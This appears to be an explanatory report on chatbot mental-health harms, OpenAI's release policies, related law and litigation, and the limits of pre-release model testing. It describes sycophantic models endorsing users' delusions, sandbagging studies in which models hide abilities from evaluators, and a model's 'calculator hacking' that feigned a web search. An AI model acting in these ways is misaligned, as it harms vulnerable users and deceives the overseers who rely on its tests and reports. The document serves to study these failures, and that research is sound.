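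A less powerful study is easier to arrange. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which could show whether symptoms began before or after the heavy use, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. For the woman with the lamps, the week of lost sleep came first, but it would appear in the comparison only if she had mentioned it to a doctor or the chatbot.

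## Were these harms foreseen, and did anyone have to test for them?

Researchers had described sycophancy, emotional dependence and reinforced delusions in print before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. But the company's own rules for releasing models and the legal requirements dealt mostly with other dangers.

### Early warnings

Worries about attachment and false belief are older than language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He concluded that briefly using a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was referring to their impression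 that ELIZA understood them, not to psychosis.

The warnings about sycophancy were more technical. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) that training a model on human approval could produce a "sycophant", which seeks approval instead of doing what is good for people. In December 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues published a test for sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They put an invented user biography before a question and checked whether the model's answer followed the views in the biography. Their largest models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language technology research.

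In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) then looked for a cause. They found sycophancy in five commercial and open assistants. They also found that, in the human ratings developers use in training, an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs. Raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its own update, although its ratings were thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses from ordinary users.

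Research on companion apps gave an early warning about emotional dependence. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed Reddit posts by Replika users and described people who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs. OpenAI gave its own warning in the *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024, which reported that some people in early testing had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study the effects over longer periods, and the four-week trial with MIT followed. The text version of GPT-4o had been on the market for three months when the system card was published.

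Østergaard's warning about delusions appeared in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. He reasoned that chatbots feel like real people even though users know they aren't, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Hardly anyone understands how the programs work, which also leaves plenty of room for suspicion. One of his imagined patients believes a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on him. Østergaard predicted the outcome but not the main mechanism in the later chat logs, where the chatbot agrees with a user's belief and builds on it. He was also writing for psychiatrists, and advised them to look out for patients with such delusions.

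The dates below show how long each warning took to reach OpenAI's release process.

| Harm | Early warning | Public test | OpenAI published scores with a new model | Could a bad score stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2021 (Cotra) | December 2022 (Perez and colleagues) | August 2025 (GPT-5) | OpenAI promised this in May 2025 |
| Emotional dependence | 2022 (Laestadius and colleagues) | March 2025 (Phang and colleagues' classifiers) | November 2025 (GPT-5.1) | OpenAI announced no blocking score |
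| Reinforced delusions | August 2023 (Østergaard) | 2025 (*The Psychogenic Machine*) | November 2025 (GPT-5.1) | OpenAI announced no blocking score |

A company may run tests that it doesn't publish, so the fourth column gives the latest likely dates. Other developers had their own timetables. Anthropic, for example, reported on sycophancy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The three failures differed in how well the harm was understood and whether a test for it existed. A usable sycophancy test had existed for more than two years when OpenAI launched the April update without testing for sycophancy. OpenAI knew about emotional dependence and was studying it, but had no good estimate of how common or serious it was. Delusions come closest to what Aven calls an unknown known, since a psychiatrist had already described the hazard. But a developer that wanted to test for it in early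 2025 would probably have had to write its own test.

It is easy to judge developers unfairly in hindsight, because people had also warned of many other things that chatbots might do, and some of those have not happened. A developer can't tell from an editorial about a possible harm whether to expect ten cases or 100,000. But the editorial is still a reason to look, and the sycophancy papers went beyond speculation by reporting measurements.

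### What OpenAI's own rules covered

OpenAI's main rules for dangerous models are in its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, a model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in every category. The company would not release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place.

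On 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o update began to reach users, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development too.

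The company also said it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (something that wasn't possible before) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Emotional dependence does not meet several of these conditions. It grows slowly, people became attached to things and to one another long before chatbots, and in early 2025 OpenAI could not measure it well before a release.

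In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped the sycophantic update, although the timing looks bad. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it tested whether the model's writing could shift people's political opinions, and rated persuasion a borderline medium risk, which permitted release. But a model can do harm by flattering people without changing their minds, as with the woman who already suspected that the street lamps were reacting to her.

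Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework, for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold still concerned a powerful capability that somebody could misuse to cause harm on a severe scale.

In October 2025, OpenAI expanded its baseline tests for future releases, but outside the Preparedness Framework. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. By February 2026, it was also developing tests that simulate extended conversations, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

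These tests are less closely tied to the release decision than the capability thresholds are. OpenAI's framework sets out what to do once the company decides that a model has reached High in biology, but somebody has to judge whether a worse score for emotional reliance matters. The May 2025 promise to block launches covered hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. Those categories clearly include sycophancy, but less clearly a slow increase in dependence. In every case, the company makes the rule, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough.

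### What the law required

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI signed. The Code requires signatories to consider three sources of risk: a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its "affordances", meaning the tools, access and conditions of use that affect what it does in practice. Affordances include the number of users and the vulnerability of particular groups. On paper, a developer that followed this list would have to consider a chatbot's tendency to flatter users as well as who those users are.

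But the sources matter only if they lead to a "systemic risk", which the Act defines as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. Flattery is not specific to powerful models, and older or weaker models can be worse. The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. This description fits a propaganda campaign better than it fits a chatbot that tells a lonely man every night that it is there for him.

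A developer could still identify dependence or delusions as an additional systemic risk, because the Act's definition also mentions public health and effects that spread at scale. The case for doing so is reasonable when a model has hundreds of millions of users, but the Code leaves much of that judgement to the developer. Signatories also commit to reporting serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health, but these reports come after the harm has happened. The Act separately bans some systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities and cause significant harm, but the ban does not specify which tests a developer should run.

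Two California laws each cover part of this subject, and both have been in force since 1 January 2026. One of them, the frontier model law SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

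The other law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general chatbot like ChatGPT may well qualify. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue.

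One California law requires developers to assess a model's catastrophic risks before release, and another requires safeguards while people use companion chatbots. As enacted, neither law requires developers to measure before release how often a model flatters its users, deepens their dependence or endorses their delusions.

### "Unforeseeable use" in court

Where no rule requires testing, a court may still decide afterwards that a company should have anticipated a harm. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025). He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green, *The Dark Side of AI*). Adam died two weeks before the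 sycophantic update, so the case concerns the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later restored, or an earlier one.

OpenAI's lawyers answered in November 2025 that, to the extent that anything caused the death, the cause was Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Defendants often list every defence they might later need, so this doesn't show that OpenAI believed nobody could have foreseen a suicidal teenager using ChatGPT.

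Most of OpenAI's answer was about causation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also told it that people ignored his cries for help. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and deliberately bypassed its safety filters. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats.

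Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the plaintiffs' case, claims that OpenAI twice removed suicide safeguards to increase engagement, and that the amended complaint therefore accuses the company of intentional misconduct rather than the reckless indifference alleged in the first complaint.

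OpenAI's training guidelines are part of the evidence that it foresaw people would talk to its models about suicide. According to TIME, the guidelines in July 2022 required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI changed them so that the model should stay in the conversation but must not encourage self-harm. Edelson says the company did this to keep people engaged. A more innocent explanation is that a flat refusal could leave someone in distress feeling even more alone.

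The ban in the terms of use can similarly also be used against OpenAI, because companies usually prohibit uses that they expect. In California, misuse fully excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Car makers, for example, have to allow for crashes even though drivers are supposed to avoid them. OpenAI has a stronger argument that ChatGPT did not cause this particular death, which the court would have to decide separately.

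Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how precisely one describes it. OpenAI can foresee that some users will be suicidal without knowing which ones. It has relied on this difference in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the accused man, who had talked to ChatGPT, was planning (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That may be a good defence to the claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody about him, but it is a weaker defence to a claim about the product's design, because a designer has to consider the whole range of likely users.

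The most important documents for establishing what OpenAI knew when Raine died are those from before April 2025, such as the system card, the training guidelines and any internal warnings. OpenAI's later statistics can't establish this. Its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning came out in October 2025, six months after his death.

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank, which represents a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight cases involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In their motion, the plaintiffs blame a combination of stored memory,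 human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability. Only some of these are features of the model itself, so testing the model alone could not have covered the whole design they object to.

The proceeding is still at an early stage. In August 2026, a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Neither his order nor the one in February decided whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harms. A federal judge has let a separate suit continue on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed himself after killing his mother. The suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The ruling addressed whether two lawsuits could run at once and did not assess whether the allegation was true, according to Legal Newsline's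 *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The courts may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, since product liability traditionally doesn't apply to services. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). Lawyers also disagree about whether an earlier ruling on Character.AI treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. That case settled before the court reached the merits.

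Some newer lawsuits depend less on foreseeability. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. These suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The company's public statements are therefore at issue, along with the testing behind them. Four new private suits, filed the same day, will probably join the San Francisco proceeding.

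### Should release rules centre on capabilities?

The case for capability rules begins with how bad the worst outcome could be. In an invented example, a model with a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people would account for 100 deaths on average. A chatbot with 900 million users that contributed to the death of one user in nine million would also account for 100. Despite the equal averages, the attack would be harder to limit because it would happen all at once, and withdrawing the model couldn't undo it. The chatbot's harms would occur one at a time, so the company could notice the first few and change the product.

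Capability rules are also easier to apply before release. A developer can ask experts whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, without having to observe millions of users. No company could prove that nobody would become dependent on its chatbot, so a rule requiring that proof would take the chatbot away from people who benefit from it.

But harm can be corrected later only if somebody notices it, and correction can't help people who have already died. A suicide in one family and a psychotic episode in another may look unrelated, especially when both people were already ill. Under California's law on frontier models, 100 such deaths would count as 100 incidents with one death each, so they would never reach the threshold of 50 in a single incident.

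The requirement that a risk be measurable has a similar weakness. If a company must test only for what it can already measure, it has little reason to develop a test for anything else. The table above is consistent with this concern, since OpenAI added mental health emergencies to its standard tests only after reports of harm and the first lawsuits. Capability thresholds are also poorly suited to detecting these harms, because GPT-4o did not have to become more capable to become more flattering.

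Rules for propensities could differ from the thresholds for weapons by requiring a developer to explain or fix, before release, any large increase in sycophancy over the previous version. To comply in April 2025, OpenAI would have needed only a sycophancy test from 2022 and a copy of the previous model.

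## What can testing the model alone establish about each kind?

Testing a model alone can prove that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. A developer can also count flattering replies without observing any users, which makes a rule against rising sycophancy practical. But these tests can't predict how many people a chatbot will hurt.

### Capability as a maximum

Suppose $s(w,e)$ is the success rate on some task of a model with weights $w$ when people use method $e$, which could be a prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts or a round of light training. The model's capability at the task is its best success rate over all the methods in a set $E$:

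$$C(w)=\max_{e\in E}s(w,e).$$

A test measures how often a model succeeds with one method, and the model's best possible success rate is at least that high. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a security benchmark. Another project then connected the same model to different software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

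More attempts with the original software would have measured the 5% more precisely without revealing the 71%. If a model fails 300 independent attempts with one method, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate with that method is below 1%, but this puts no limit on the success rate with any other method. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is a claim about a testing configuration unless it states how the testers tried to bring out those abilities.

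The answer also depends on which methods belong in $E$. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts only "reasonable" prompts, those that don't supply the ability themselves. In a test of French vocabulary, for example, the prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Light training is harder to classify because it can add abilities as well as reveal them.

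Some researchers define capability differently. *Position* (2025), which compares theories of capability, describes some tests that report average performance and others that estimate which skills a system has mastered. An average is useful to a company choosing a model for routine work, but a dangerous ability is better defined by the model's maximum performance, because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one method that works.

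Once researchers choose $E$, the model's weights determine the answer before release. GPT-4 Turbo could already exploit all those flaws on the day it scored 5%. The weights even determine how the model would respond to software that nobody has written yet. In principle, then, a developer could find any latent capability before release. In practice, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, the developer has no principled way to tell when it has found the best method.

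### Searching for an ability that someone has hidden

Testers usually don't know what they have missed, so they can't easily measure how good they are at finding hidden abilities. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

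Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice knowledge test required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from a weak model restored less, no matter how many the researchers used.

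The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which requires only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the problems, because the locked model then gave too few correct answers to reward.

In that experiment, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could find sandbagging, the concealment of abilities during a test, without knowing this. One team prepared five models, two that hid an ability and three that did not, and could add distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing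 one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three of the others. After up to 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Training was much better at recovering abilities than at revealing which models had hidden them. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too. A developer worried about a dangerous ability may not care whether the model was sandbagging, since it has to plan for the higher score either way.

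However, training on other tasks didn't recover the hidden abilities, so the developer has to know which ability to look for and have at least one correct example. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can supply such an example for a type of security flaw that no human has discovered. The researchers had also planted these abilities themselves, and Greenblatt and colleagues caution that abilities from ordinary training may be less prominent and so harder to recover.

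Barnett and Thiergart argue that to prevent misuse, testers need to find every ability that attackers could find, but not the model's true maximum. A developer has some advantages over attackers because it can fine-tune the model and test a version without safety training. It loses much of this advantage if it publishes the weights or somebody steals them. The argument doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human has found.

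*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers have a large margin of safety before arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, much like the safety buffer Davidson and colleagues suggested. Its example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model in ChatGPT today.

### Expected harm depends on the users

Let $N$ be the number of users and $s_c$ the share of them who use the model in context $c$. Let $r_c$ be the rate at which the model behaves badly in that context, and $h_c$ the chance that the bad behaviour hurts the person. The expected number of people hurt is

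$$H=N\sum_c s_c\,r_c\,h_c.$$

Tests of the model can measure only $r_c$. The other quantities depend on the product and on people's lives.

Suppose a company uses one model in two products, a homework helper and a companion app. The model fails in 2% of conversations with vulnerable people, for instance by endorsing a delusion. For simplicity, suppose each vulnerable user has one conversation.

| | Homework helper | Companion app |
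|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share in vulnerable conversations | 0.01% | 5% |
| People in vulnerable conversations | 100 | 50,000 |
| Model's failure rate | 2% | 2% |
| Expected failures | 2 | 1,000 |

The companion app produces 500 times as many failures as the homework helper with the same model. Each failure in the companion app may also be more likely to hurt someone. Suppose one failure in 50 hurts a user of the homework helper, who probably has parents and teachers nearby, and one in 10 hurts a user of the companion app. The expected number of people hurt is then 0.04 for the homework helper and 100 for the companion app.

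If two products use the same model but cause different harms, a test that examines only the model must give the same result for both, so it can't predict the harm in both. A longer or better test wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the model. With a hidden ability, the information is in the weights, but the testers have failed to extract it.

Engineers in older industries deal with this by specifying the conditions of use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, whereas safety work on the most advanced AI models typically isn't limited to a specific application. A company could describe the intended use of a homework helper fairly precisely, but a general chatbot is harder to specify because the same teenager might use it for algebra in the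 afternoon and for company late at night.

Measuring $r_c$ is still a good way to compare two versions of a model. If the rate doubles in every context and nothing else changes, the expected harm doubles too, whatever the other quantities are. The comparison is harder when a new version improves in one context and gets worse in another. An update that halves flattery about business plans but doubles agreement with delusions could raise or lower the total harm, and the developer can't tell which without some idea of $s_c$ and $h_c$.

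Testers also have to recreate a context before they can measure $r_c$ in it. For the woman with the street lamps, that could require recreating hundreds of earlier messages.

### How many users would a company have to watch?

A company could watch some real users before a full release, but it would need a lot of them to study a rare harm. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives a realistic figure to work with. A random sample of $n$ users has a 95% chance of including at least one such person when

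$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.0007)}\approx 4{,}300.$$

A fairly small trial would therefore probably include someone with these signs, but it would not show whether a new model makes them more common. Suppose the new version raises the share by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, that would be 112,000 more people. In a trial with 4,300 users in each group, the company would expect about 3.0 cases with the old version and 3.6 with the new one, and chance could easily hide such a small difference.

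To detect it reliably, the number of users in each group would have to be

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx 616{,}000,$$

where $p_1$ is 0.0007 and $p_2$ is 0.00084. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The company should then expect about 431 cases in one group and 517 in the other. A doubling to 0.14% would be much easier to detect, with about 34,000 users in each group.

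OpenAI could easily find 1.2 million people, about 0.15% of its weekly users, but many smaller companies don't have that many customers. The trial would also expose 616,000 people to a version that might be worse, so it is closer to a limited release than to a test of the model. Even then, the result could mislead, because people who trust the new version more may tell it about symptoms they would have kept from the old one. The count would then rise even if nobody had become more ill.

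Medicine has a similar problem. Weidinger and colleagues write that unexpected side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate before a drug's release, especially in groups that trials covered poorly. Reports to a US database after release helped reveal cases of heart inflammation (myocarditis) following COVID-19 vaccination. This led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

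Testing the model takes far fewer replies because the tester can write the rare conversation instead of waiting for it. Distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 4% one, with the same error limits, takes only about 1,100 replies from each version. But the tester chose the conversations, so the replies don't show how often such conversations happen.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

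The model's failure rate can be too low to measure in an ordinary test. If one reply in a million is dangerous, a developer that checks 1,000 replies will almost certainly see none, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce about 1,000 dangerous replies daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that at this scale, behaviour almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity after release.

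In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such behaviour from a small sample. They start with each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to that query will show the behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The researchers could usually calculate the chance of a specific harmful reply from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, so they didn't have to generate a million replies to measure it.

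They then use the worst queries in the sample to estimate how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be. Suppose the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries is $10^{-k}$. They assume that $k$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of getting a dangerous reply ($k=6$), and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance ($k=4$). Here, a tenfold increase in queries multiplies $k$ by two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a $k$ of about 2.67, or one chance in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have a $k$ of about 1.78, or one chance in 60. A developer could see no dangerous replies in its test and still predict that some customer's query will get one fairly often. The real method fits a line through the ten highest values instead of relying on two.

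Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean anything from one in 100 to one in 10,000, but such a forecast is still far more useful than a test that found nothing.

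The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. They did in the experiments, because the researchers generated one large pool of queries and divided it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 7,725 versions of harmful requests, where estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the risk in the other 70%. Neither result shows what would happen if users began to ask for something new. For example, a sample of daytime questions about spreadsheets might support a good forecast for a million more such questions, but not for a night-long series of messages about street lamps.

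Jones and colleagues suggest sampling from past use or from a small trial with real users, which would help if future users behave like past ones. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many queries as a test contains.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs by working through increasingly extreme versions of it. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce fairly long answers, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and 30% of those produce answers long enough to worry the developer. The probability of an answer that long is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Each new round concentrates on the worst prompts so far, so the method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 evaluations.

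The prompts came from a fixed mathematical procedure based on another language model, and the estimates varied substantially when the researchers changed that procedure. The researchers therefore present their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour happens in use.

### Release changes how people use a model

Even a perfect record of past conversations may be a poor guide to future ones. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adjust their queries to a new model, and that other users may use it in new settings because of what it can do. If the new model remembers more or gives better advice, people may bring it problems they would never have mentioned to the old one, and which are therefore missing from the company's logs.

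Suppose a company improves its chatbot so that the failure rate in personal conversations falls from 2% to 1%. In the old version, 1% of its 1,000,000 users had such conversations, so there were 200 failures. From the test results and usage logs, the company forecasts 100 failures for the new version. But people find the new version a much better listener, so the share of users who have personal conversations rises to 3%, and there are 300 failures. This isn't necessarily worse, because many of the extra users may get help that they wouldn't have found elsewhere. But the number of failures is three times the forecast, even though the test and the logs were both accurate.

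In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people assigned personal topics became more willing to take personal problems to an AI, which is some evidence that use itself can increase $s_c$. Nobody has shown how much any one release contributed to the growth in personal advice that OpenAI noticed.

A larger sample of old conversations would not solve the problem, because it wouldn't include people who start to confide in the chatbot only after the release. A hidden ability, however, is already present at release. OpenAI's o3 was just as good at locating photographs before thousands of people began to play with it.

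### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a model makes sense only in a particular context. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. A criminal can ask a model to write it without showing it the harmful link or attachment, so the model can't distinguish the request from an honest one. The only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails would be to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, have to be outside the model.

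The two-product example supports their claim about harm, but their argument about missing information applies less well to a chatbot that reinforces delusions. A criminal leaves the harmful part out of the request, whereas the woman with the street lamps describes her belief in every message. The chatbot may have no information about her lack of sleep, but the conversation contains enough for a well-trained model to avoid telling her that she has a special gift. The developer can therefore reduce $r_c$ by changing the model.

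Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they agree that studying models makes sense when the problem is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice. They also list a few kinds of output that are harmful in any context, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or deployment context, so a blanket rule for either is unhelpful.

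A more specific reply is that a propensity is a property of the model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. A tendency that existed only in one set of test questions should not have carried over to other tasks.

But the same research shows how easily context can change a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed their models' propensities in both directions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on their method, describes using system prompts to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3. A company that puts a model into a companion app writes its own system prompt and may ask for more warmth. If it does, a developer that tested only the default version will have measured a propensity that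 the app's users never encounter.

Both sides are partly right about whether propensity belongs to the model. The weights determine how often a model will behave badly in each exact situation, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, so the way this rate varies across situations is a property of the model. A single overall rate also depends on the mix of situations, so Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as a property of the model together with the distribution of prompts. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) suggests that testers should look for the circumstances that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour, which would show how the rate varies instead of averaging it.

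Capability, defined as the most a model can do, doesn't depend on how common each situation is, because one successful method is enough to show that the model can do a task. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is compatible with this, since they want red teams to find out what attackers could do with the newest models so that others can prepare defences in time.

A developer can therefore report before release that its model endorses a delusion in 2% of a specified set of conversations. But the developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the model is safe, because 2% might be tolerable in the homework helper and far too high in the companion app.

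## How far can more realistic testing close the gap?

A developer that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on real user conversations instead of invented prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in use. Invented prompts can show only how often a model misbehaves in situations the tester has thought of, whereas real conversations also show how common each situation is.

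### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a student asks GPT-5.2 to plan a history essay, gets an outline and then asks for three sources. OpenAI removes GPT-5.2's answer to that last request, along with everything after it, and has the unreleased GPT-5.4 answer instead. Another model then grades the new answer for each kind of bad behaviour on a list, such as presenting an invented fact as true. OpenAI repeats this with a large random sample of conversations, and the share of bad answers is its forecast for the new model. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real answers, so OpenAI can see how accurate the forecast was.

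An automated audit also searches the new answers for bad behaviour that isn't on the list. GPT-5.1 had introduced one such behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that the audit would have caught this beforehand. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

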